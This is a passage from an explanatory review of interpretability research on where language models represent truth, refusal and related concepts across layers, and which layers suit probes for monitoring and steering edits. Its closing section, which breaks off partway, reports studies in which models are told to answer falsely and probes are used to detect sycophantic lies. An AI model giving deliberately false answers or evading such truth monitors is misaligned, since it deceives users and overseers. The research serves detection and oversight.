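# At what depth language models represent harm, refusal, truth and persona, and which layers are best for monitoring and steering

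## Layers, stages and how a depth profile is measured

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the input through a stack of layers in order. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Across these layers, the model represents information that matters for safety, including whether a request is harmful, whether a statement is true, whether to refuse, and which character the model is playing. Researchers can measure at which layer a concept becomes readable from the model's activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and at which layer changing the concept's representation changes the output. Developers need the first measurement to place a monitor and the second to place an intervention, and the two layers may differ. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models,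 whose parameters anyone can download, because the measurements require access to the activations.

### The residual stream

For every token in its input a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes two further vectors and adds them to it. The attention update gathers information from the token and those before it. The MLP update (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network inside the layer) depends only on the vector at the token itself. The equations that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give for layer l condense to three lines, where hₗ is the residual stream entering the layer and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size:

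aₗ = Attentionₗ(Norm(hₗ))

mₗ = MLPₗ(Norm(hₗ + aₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, and a layer can only add to it. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model trained to follow instructions, it has 2,560 numbers at each of 34 layers. Researchers can therefore read or edit the same token position at any depth. A classifier or an edit made of 2,560 numbers fits every layer, and whatever one layer adds stays in the sum until another layer cancels it. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) shows this as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. An edit to one cell can change only cells above it, in the same column or in columns to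 its right, because attention doesn't use later tokens.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that a weighted sum can read features out of a highly nonlinear model because some of the model's own components also read them linearly. The unembedding and the part of attention that copies content between tokens are plain matrices, so any feature they pick up across many contexts must lie along the same few directions in all of those contexts. To test this, Saurez, Lee and Har trained a two-layer transformer with a nonlinear output stage on modular division. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear classifier on the same activations reached about 20%. The argument applies only to features that some later component picks up, and it doesn't guarantee that a researcher's classifier has found the same direction as that component.

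Simple addition is also an incomplete description of how layers interact. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that in five of seven major open models, adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's updates. Directions also change with depth. For 203 words in Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues compared the direction that represents the word at the output with the direction that, at a given layer, most raises the word's eventual score. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. A direction found at one layer may therefore be wrong a dozen layers later.

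Researchers usually compare layers across models of different sizes by relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. There is decent evidence that this comparison is meaningful. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the separately trained 14B version, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the share of layers a model effectively uses stays roughly constant across model sizes and task difficulties, and after training for long reasoning. Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, which shifts relative depth by 0.08 in a 12-layer model and about 0.01 in an 80-layer one.

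### Four stages of inference

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the most influential account of what layers do at each depth. The team deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models as they ran. Without retraining, the models retained 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and the damage was concentrated in the first and last layers. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers ruined some models' predictions but did limited damage to the GPT-2 models. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting, which suggests that the order of neighbouring layers there hardly matters.

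*No Free Swap* (2026) extends the test from neighbouring layers to all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium (24 layers). It scores each pair by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is 0 when they are identical. Most pairs within layers 3–12 scored below 0.10, and every pair that included the first or last layer scored above 2.0.

Lad and colleagues proposed four stages based on these results and further measurements on 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first is detokenization, in which the model joins word fragments and neighbouring tokens into units such as words and names. Early layers attend mostly to the few preceding tokens, and one attention component in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B (32 layers) assembles words that the tokenizer has split.

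This stage now has the strongest causal support of the four. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split ordinary words into two artificial fragments, then copied the updates of single components from runs where Llama 2 7B (32 layers) rebuilt the word into runs where it failed. When the two runs differed in the first fragment, copying the attention update of layer 1, counted from 0, closed 53% of the gap, and later attention updates added little. When they differed in the second fragment, copying the same layer's MLP update closed 53%. Across twelve models, the process took place within the first 6–30% of layers. It sometimes fails. When "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" next, as if the "d" had begun a new word.

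In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds meanings that depend on context. Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined. Over the same layers, the model's provisional next-token prediction did not strongly favor any token, so the model represented the word's meaning well before that meaning affected its prediction.

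Prediction ensembling, the third stage, begins around the midpoint. The provisional prediction narrows, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% of depth. Residual sharpening follows in roughly the final tenth, where neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them and the distribution tightens further. Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries are approximate, that stages can overlap within a layer, and that individual tokens may go through them differently.

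In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer for all tokens up to some position and measured what changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had barely any effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers still mattered as much as early ones for predicting the current token. The test used only ten arithmetic problems, but the provisional predictions began to converge on the final one at the same depth. If this holds generally, editing late-layer activations on the tokens of a user's request should do little to the reply, and influencing the reply through late layers would require repeating the edit at each new token.

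*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, divides Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large proprietary model, into three regions, with boundaries at about 38% and 92% of depth. One test fed the model a blend of two country names. Before 38% of depth, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but after that they settled near one country or the other. The upper boundary agrees less well with Lad and colleagues, who place the turn towards output words at the midpoint, whereas in Sonnet 4.5 abstract content persists until just before the end. Differences in measurement methods and model size may each explain part of the gap.

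*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival "guess-then-refine" description, in which early layers already favour some next token, usually a very frequent one, and later layers replace that guess as context accumulates. This is compatible with features forming in the middle layers, but it is a reason not to assume that early layers carry no information about the output.

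Lad and colleagues did not test the four-stage hypothesis on harm or refusal, but it implies where such features should appear. Harmfulness, truth and persona all depend on context, so they should become readable in the second stage, after tokens are combined into words and before the output is settled. The words they lead to, such as the "Sorry" that opens a refusal, should emerge only in the last two stages. A harmfulness classifier that worked perfectly at the first layer would count against the hypothesis, as would one that stayed at chance until the last layer.

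### Four ways to draw a depth profile

A depth profile plots some measure of a concept against layer. Papers use different measures, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between them.

The oldest kind uses a linear probe at each layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points of a network without disturbing it. For a yes-or-no concept the probe computes

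p = σ(w · hₗ + b)

where the weights w and the offset b come from labelled examples, the network itself stays fixed, and σ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A common score for the result is AUROC: the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value near 0 means the probe separates the cases but with the labels reversed.

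In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Deeper layers cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself, so the falling error shows that the network is converting information into a form that a weighted sum can use. At a single token of a language model, a probe curve can also rise because attention has brought in information from elsewhere. Alain and Bengio also found that the random layers of a small, untrained digit-recognition network cut probe error from 8% to 2%. A probe's success at some layer is therefore weak evidence that training put the concept there, unless the researcher compares it with a baseline.

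A cheaper route to a direction needs no training at all. The difference-of-means direction at layer l is

v = (average of hₗ over examples with the property) − (average of hₗ over examples without it)

Researchers can use v to read, by measuring how far an activation extends along it, and also to write. Writing is steering: while the model runs, they replace

h → h + αv

at one layer and at one or more token positions, with α setting the strength and a negative α pushing the other way. Repeating this at each layer and scoring the model's behaviour, for instance the share of harmless requests it now refuses, gives the second kind of profile. The same α is a weaker push in late layers, where activations are larger, so Zahedi and colleagues scale the edit to the length of h.

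Ablation gives the third. To ablate a direction, one subtracts whatever the activation has along it:

h → h − (h · v̂)v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. To ablate a whole layer, one sets hₗ₊₁ = hₗ, as in the deletion experiments. Steering asks whether adding a concept is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation whether the behaviour depends on it. A flat ablation curve calls for caution, since the robustness of the middle layers implies that other layers can often cover for a missing one.

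The fourth kind applies the logit lens, which treats an intermediate layer as though it were the last:

softmax(W · Norm(hₗ))

Here W is the unembedding and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The output ranks tokens by their probability at that layer, and one can plot the rank of "Sorry" or "True" by layer. The lens is good at showing when a concept becomes a word but often misses the concept before then. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-3-4B-it has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Over 25 such questions, the logit lens listed the state among its top five words at the city token only from layer 22 of 34. The Jacobian lens, a refinement from Anthropic that corrects for the average effect of the layers above, listed it from layer 7. The relative depth at which the state first appears is therefore 0.65 with the logit lens and 0.21 with the Jacobian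 lens.

### Readable and used

Probes and lenses show what information an activation contains, but not whether the model uses it. A made-up network small enough to check by hand illustrates the difference.

Suppose a model has six layers and a residual stream of three numbers. After layer 2, the stream is (4, 1, 0) for every harmful request and (0, 0, 0) for every harmless one. Layer 3 multiplies the second number by 3 and adds the result to the third. Layers 4 to 6 add nothing, and the model refuses if the third number is above 1.5 after layer 6. No layer uses the first number. A probe that uses only the first number, with w = (1, 0, 0) and b = −2, still separates the requests with an AUROC of 1 at every layer from 2 to 6.

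| Edit | Request | Third number at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harmful | 3 | Refuses |
| None | Harmless | 0 | Answers |
| Set first number to 0 after layer 2 | Harmful | 3 | Refuses |
| Add 4 to first number after layer 2 | Harmless | 0 | Answers |
| Set second number to 0 after layer 2 | Harmful | 0 | Answers |
| Add 1 to second number after layer 2 | Harmless | 3 | Refuses |
| Add 1 to second number after layer 4 | Harmless | 0 | Answers |

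Editing the first number has no effect at any layer, and editing the second has an effect only before layer 3 has used it. Probe accuracy for the second number nevertheless stays perfect through the last layer. Both probe curves are flat, so they don't show whether or when each direction affects the output.

The difference-of-means direction, (4, 1, 0), combines the first and second numbers, but the first has no effect on refusal and accounts for about 94% of the direction's squared length. Adding the full vector to a harmless request after layer 2 causes a refusal. The vector is too weak to do so when scaled to length 1, because it then raises the second number by only 0.24 and the third by 0.73. A vector of length 1 along the second number alone is enough to cause a refusal.

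Real models contain both information that later layers use and information that they don't. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing, which a probe can find even though no later computation uses it. In the Dallas question, Texas is readable in two places in Gemma-3-4B-it: at the city token, and from layer 23 at the last token of the prompt. Zahedi and colleagues replaced the state's direction with another state's, for example Texas with California. When they did this at the city token in layer 21, the model named the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, compared with at most 8% when they did it at the last token. Copying in the city token's whole vector from a question about Oakland changed the answer up to layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25, by which point the necessary information had already reached the last token.

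How a researcher fits the probe also affects which direction it finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that ordinary least-squares probes on a toy transformer find directions that decode the target but fail when used for intervention, even when the training data contains every possible input. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave largely faithful directions once the penalty was chosen by how well interventions worked. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits probes into finer features and reports that ablating features used by both the probe and the model flipped the output far more often than ablating the same number used only by the probe. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) finds uniform probe results across all layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, even though the layers differ in causal role.

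A failed edit does not prove that the information is unused. When Zahedi and colleagues tried to exchange words in antonym and translation prompts, directions from both lenses worked at most 7% of the time, but copying the whole vector from a prompt with the other word worked in 80–88% of cases. The model was therefore using the word, but the lenses had the wrong direction for it. A steering curve that stays at zero can mean that the model does not use the information or that the direction is wrong, and copying the full activation is one way to tell which.

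## Truth and factual correctness: early for simple facts, later for computed answers

Truth is a convenient concept to track across layers because researchers can write thousands of statements that are indisputably true or false. They use these statements to look for a truth direction, a direction in the residual stream that separates a model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. Most early studies covered only one layer or a few, and some of their disagreements arose because they used different layers.

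In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell were among the first to try reading truth from a model's activations. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they fed true and false statements to OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, which have 32 layers each, and trained small neural networks to classify the statements using activations from layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. They trained each network on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not rely on cues specific to one topic. They tested no layer before 16, so their results can't show where truth first becomes readable.

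Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose which layer to study by testing where changes to the residual stream altered the model's answer. They gave LLaMA-2-13B (40 layers) two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and then an unlabelled one, which placed Chicago in Canada. They ran the prompt again with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and copied residual stream vectors from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time. Copying moved the answer towards TRUE at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model had already settled on its answer. The statement ends with a full stop, which has no truth value, so a vector there that changes the answer probably summarises the whole statement. The deepest layer at which copying this vector worked was 15, a relative depth of 0.38, and Marks and Tegmark took most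 of their measurements there.

### Nine tasks of increasing difficulty

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear probe at every layer instead. They also tested more than plain facts, using six tasks about cities and three in arithmetic.

| Task | What the check requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
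| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … |
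| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Each task has 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true. All six city tasks rely on the same knowledge of which country each city is in, so gaps in that knowledge can't explain why one task is harder than another. In the arithmetic tasks, a false answer is within 10 of the right one, so its size can't reveal that it is false.

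The four models are Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32), Gemma-2-2b-it (26) and Gemma-2-9b-it (42). The probe reads the last token of the statement, which is always a full stop. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) shows that the full stop affects what a probe can detect in the raw token embeddings, before the first layer. With a full stop, the last token is identical in the true and false versions, so the probe can only guess. Without it, the last token is the answer itself, and truth scores at the embeddings averaged 0.534 across six models.

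In Llama-3.1-8B, the F0 probe is almost perfect from layer 4 of 32, a relative depth of 0.13. F1, F2 and F3 also reach near-perfect scores in the early to middle layers. Arithmetic emerges much later, with the A1 probe still at an AUROC of about 0.65 at layer 12. True and false sums separate clearly only in later layers, such as layer 25 (relative depth 0.78), and those with two or three operations are still largely mixed there. F4 and F5 also emerge late, and the F4 probe's score peaks at about 0.82.

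F3 is among the easy tasks even though it mentions counting, because with two cities and a claim about exactly two, the model only has to check that both are in the country, as in F2. Poulis and colleagues tested this by lengthening the list. The score dropped at three cities and changed very little at four or five. They acknowledge that harder statements also tend to be longer, which could affect the probe. But length alone is a poor explanation, because almost all of the drop comes with the third city and because "37 + 15 = 52", one of the shortest statements in the set, belongs to a task that emerges late.

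The more natural explanation is that the model has to finish the arithmetic before it can judge the statement. It can recall where Paris is, but it has to compute 37 + 15 before it can compare the result with 52, and a probe can't detect a judgment the model hasn't made yet. All four models had to do this in a single pass, without writing down intermediate results. No one has tested whether larger models, or models trained to reason at length, show the same delay.

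A probe can separate true from false statements even when the truth direction accounts for little of the variance in their activations. At layer 25, a probe does this for both F0 and A1, but the direction accounts for 17% of the variance between F0 statements and only about 1% for A1.

### Why early probes fail on negated statements

At layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, an eighth of the way through the model, a probe separates true from false simple statements such as "Paris is in France" almost perfectly, but a negation test is strong evidence that it isn't detecting truth. Poulis and colleagues took the probe trained on plain statements (F0) at each layer and applied it to negated ones (F1) at the same layer. From layer 4 to layer 10, the AUROC was close to 0, which means the probe separated true from false negated statements very well but with the labels reversed. In the middle layers, the same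 kind of probe began to classify both plain and negated statements correctly.

A probe that detects only whether a city and country are associated, as Paris and France are but Paris and Australia aren't, would produce this pattern. Plain statements are true when they pair associated names and false when they don't, and adding "not" reverses this. The probe would therefore score 1 on plain statements and 0 on negated ones without detecting truth. Marks and Tegmark had proposed such a "close association" feature in 2023.

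Some algebra makes the transition easier to follow. At a given layer, let t_A be the difference-of-means direction for plain (affirmative) statements, true minus false, and t_N the same for negated ones. Then define

g = (t_A + t_N) / 2

p = (t_A − t_N) / 2

so that t_A = g + p and t_N = g − p. The general truth direction g points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-dependent direction p points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones, as an association between names would. Now suppose a probe points along t_A. On negated statements, its average score for true ones exceeds its average score for false ones by

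t_A · t_N = |g|² − |p|²

If p is longer than g, this is negative and the probe is reversed. If they are equally long, the probe doesn't separate true statements from false ones on average. If g is longer, the probe works.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explains about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, each explains about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explains more, and the polarity-dependent direction's share is falling. If these shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths of p and g, the formula predicts that a probe will be reversed at layer 7, useless near layer 12 and working at layer 16, which matches how the transferred probes behaved.

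Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler analysed layer 12 in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They explained the failure on negated statements by a two-dimensional subspace, spanned by a general and a polarity-dependent direction, and reported it in models including Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Llama 3 8B. Poulis and colleagues think this layer is partway through a transition, since one direction dominates a few layers earlier and the other a few layers later. Their case is strong for Llama-3.1-8B. The description of layer 12 still holds, but it no longer gives reason to think that a model represents truth with two equal directions at every layer.

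Marks and Tegmark had already plotted this transition in an appendix. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite for plain and negated statements. The two directions are at right angles around layer 12 of 40 and align in later layers. Poulis and colleagues added measurements of the transition.

Vicidomini found the same reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers), but deeper. At layer 14, a direction fitted to plain statements scored 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. Layer 14 is halfway through the network, a depth at which the general direction was already ahead in Llama-3.1-8B, so a probe in the middle layers can still fail on negated statements. The smaller model may need a larger share of its layers to reach the same stage. *Probing the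 Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the plain-statement and general directions agree more closely in more capable models. Marks and Tegmark saw something similar in larger models: statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B but along a shared direction in LLaMA-2-70B.

These results also fit Lad and colleagues' four-stage account better than the raw F0 curve does. That account places context-dependent meaning in the second stage, towards the middle of the network. The signal at layer 4 can come from the association between two names alone, whereas a truth value that reflects the word "not" appears between about 0.4 and 0.5 of depth in Llama-3.1-8B.

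Vicidomini also asked which part of a layer writes the truth direction. Across fourteen models from six families, the attention update contributed more than the MLP update at the layer where truth was most readable. One layer later, the MLP update pushed against the direction. Removing that update's component along the truth direction restored readability in 17 of 18 interventions, while removing a random direction changed nothing. A truth probe's curve therefore falls after its peak partly because the next layers actively erase the direction, and not only because other information crowds in.

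### Steering towards true answers

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction their probes identified. They fitted directions to statements about cities, added or subtracted them at the ends of statements about Spanish vocabulary, and measured how much the model's TRUE or FALSE judgment changed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from plain and negated city statements scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The weights of a logistic regression probe, which was trained on the same data and classified statements about as accurately, scored 0.33 and 0.52.

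The result is good evidence that the model uses what this direction encodes, but weaker evidence that the direction encodes truth. As a control, Marks and Tegmark fitted a direction that separates likely from unlikely continuations in text with no factual content. It classified truth poorly on many datasets, yet scored 0.70 and 0.54 as an intervention. In the Spanish statements, true endings are usually also probable, which may partly explain those scores.

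*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attempt to make a model's own answers more truthful. The method acts on attention heads, units that work in parallel inside a layer's attention and each add their own vector to the attention update. Li and colleagues paired questions from TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, with true and false answers. In LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, they trained a linear probe on every head's output at the last token to tell the true answers from the false ones. Many heads scored no better than chance. The best, in layer 14 (relative depth 0.44), was right on 83.3% of held-out pairs, and the informative heads were mostly in the early to middle layers.

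To steer, they picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's output z at every new token:

z → z + ασθ

Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α sets the strength, usually 15. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by replying "I have no comment" to everything.

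| Model | Truthful and informative, before → after | Truthful, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 43.5% | 31.6% → 49.1% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. For these two models, Li and colleagues fitted the directions on half of the questions at a time and tested on the other half, whereas the LLaMA-7B run used only 5% of the questions. Vicuna's two final scores differ because many of its answers became truthful by becoming uninformative. For LLaMA-7B, putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than steering, with a combined score of 49.5%. Adding steering to the examples raised the score only to 51.4%.

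Some of the benefit carried over to questions not used to fit the directions. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

As in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the choice of direction mattered more for steering than would be expected from reading accuracy. Steering along the difference of means gave a combined score of 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for probe weights, 31.2% for a random direction and 30.5% with no steering. Shifting all heads instead of the best 48 gave 35.4%. Li and colleagues edited accurate heads in whichever layers they occurred, so their experiment supports steering selected heads but doesn't identify the best layer.

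### Judging a supplied answer and predicting one's own error

Truth probes can be used to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained a probe at every layer of three instruct models. The models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and were compressed to 4-bit weights to fit on a consumer graphics card. The table gives each model's best linear probe on TruthfulQA, on HaluEval-QA, whose questions come with a passage of evidence, and on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia.

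| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.914 at layer 13 | 0.904 at layer 16 | 0.915 at layer 19 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.998 at layer 15 | 0.998 at layer 18 | 0.997 at layer 19 |
| FEVER | 0.955 at layer 17 | 0.960 at layer 14 | 0.921 at layer 20 |

When the probes were small neural networks, Llama's TruthfulQA peak moved to layer 14 with the same score, and Qwen's peaks ran as deep as layer 25. Aiersilan puts the peak band at 40–90% of depth. Most of that range comes from differences between model families. Linear probes peak at 41–56% of depth in Llama and Mistral and at 68–71% in Qwen.

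The range of layers that score near the top is more informative than the exact peak, because each test split holds only about 80 items and the reported score is the best of up to 33 depths. On a fourth, artificial benchmark of simple facts, several late layers of Llama all scored 1.000, so the last one came out as "best" only by accident.

HaluEval-QA also has a much shallower signal. In Llama's first layer, attention from the last token of an answer was more spread out when the answer was hallucinated, and this measure alone reached an AUROC of 0.941. Supported answers repeat or match words in the passage, so attention can concentrate on those words. The first layer had no comparable signal on the benchmarks without a passage, so this is probably another case of early layers carrying a cue that correlates with truth.

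In these "hallucination" experiments, the benchmark supplied every answer, true or false, and the probe classified it from the model's activations, so none of the errors were the model's own. This is the same task as classifying "Paris is in France" as true or false. Detecting a model's own errors is different because the labels depend on which questions that model gets wrong. The model has also just ranked the false answer above the alternatives, so its activations may contain little that marks the answer as false.

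Vicidomini found that a single direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B separated true from false with a score of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce. On CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure relations, the score was 0.792, and the model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of those facts. These results give a reason to expect a weaker truth signal where the model lacks knowledge, which is also where it's most likely to fabricate an answer.

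*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes between detecting answer-level errors from activations before the model generates an answer and after it has processed the complete answer. Before generation, there is no statement to judge, so a probe has to detect something closer to whether the model can answer the question. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) compared five depths in this setting, from the first layer to the last. The best depth varied with model and task, but intermediate layers were consistently among the most informative.

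Medical questions gave similar depths. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), the best layers were 10 in PMC-LLaMA-7B, 14 in Meditron-7B, 15 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 17 in BioMistral-7B, all of which have 32 layers. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes detected hallucinations, but steering along the detected signal did not correct them.

### Is there one truth direction?

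Serious evidence supports the claim that a model has a single direction for truth, valid across topics and kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on number comparisons could classify Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B. Bürger and colleagues used the two directions they had identified to train a classifier on simple affirmative and negated statements, then tested it on 52 realistic scenarios in which Llama 3 8B itself lied. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), found that probes trained on one dataset transferred badly, but those trained on more than 40 transferred robustly.

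Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained only on one-operation sums classified the statements in F0 to F2 with a mean AUROC of 0.96. Sums and statements about cities share almost no vocabulary, so the two kinds of truth must have some direction in common by that depth.

Probes transfer poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 itself reached 0.82. A probe trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. The same limit appeared in all four models. It is partly due to the activations, because where even a probe trained on the task does poorly, there is little for another probe to detect. On F4, however, there is a readable direction that the F3 probe does not detect.

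Prompt wording also affects truth probes. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the resulting probe directions were almost orthogonal to those from the bare statements, and probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy sharply at some layers. The question alone didn't cause this, since the direction stayed close to the original when the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer:". A plausible reason is that "Answer:" makes the model prepare a reply at the final token, and the probe picks up that preparation along with the truth of the statement. The instruction also improved some transfer, with the one-operation probe reaching 1.0 on F0 to F2.

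Adding context also changes the direction of the truth vector, by an amount that depends on depth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared the truth vector for a statement alone with the vector for the same statement after a relevant passage. The two were roughly orthogonal in early layers and did not become identical at any depth in any model. They were closest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Mistral-Nemo-12B (40 layers), and between layers 20 and 25 in two 36-layer models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. When the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, the vectors tended to move apart again in later layers.

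The most direct challenge comes from *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), which compared directions for the correctness of a model's answers and found almost no overlap between tasks. Because it studied models' own answers, the result may not hold for statements supplied to a model. Orthogonal directions also don't prove that the underlying concepts are separate. Activations vary along relatively few of their thousands of dimensions, so two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still classify every case the same way.

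In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by weighting each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. This adjusted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (80 layers), reading layer 33 (0.41). Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. But the probes failed almost completely (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user.

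A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies. So a shared direction did exist, but a probe trained on one kind of truth had failed to find it, which is why the earlier transfer failed. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have general directions, directions shared by a few domains, and directions specific to one. This accounts for more of the evidence than either simpler position, and it explains why Liu and colleagues needed so many datasets. The arrangement also depends on training. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70B base model and 0.62 in the instruct model.

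The general direction was less useful for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues added truth directions at layer 15 of 32 and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer to a factual question relative to a wrong one. Most domain-specific directions helped slightly, by an average of 0.05 on a logarithmic scale, while the general direction hurt by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe can combine several specific directions into a general one that the model doesn't use. However, the test questions were all factual, and the general direction also had to cover sycophancy, so it might do better on a test with more varied questions.

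## Models told to answer falsely: truth and the chosen answer at different depths

When a model answers honestly, its verdict on a statement usually matches the statement's truth, so a probe could be detecting either. Telling the model to lie separates the two. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge factual statements with one word, "True" or "False", under three prompts. The truthful prompt described an honest assistant that must assess the statement correctly, the deceptive prompt described a dishonest assistant that must assess it incorrectly, and the neutral prompt mentioned neither.

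Some models followed the instruction to lie much more often than others. On plain statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 97% of the time under the truthful prompt and 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct went from 98% to 16%. On negated statements, they were still right 32% and 44% of the time, respectively, when told to lie. Mistral-7B mostly didn't follow the instruction and got 92% of plain statements right.

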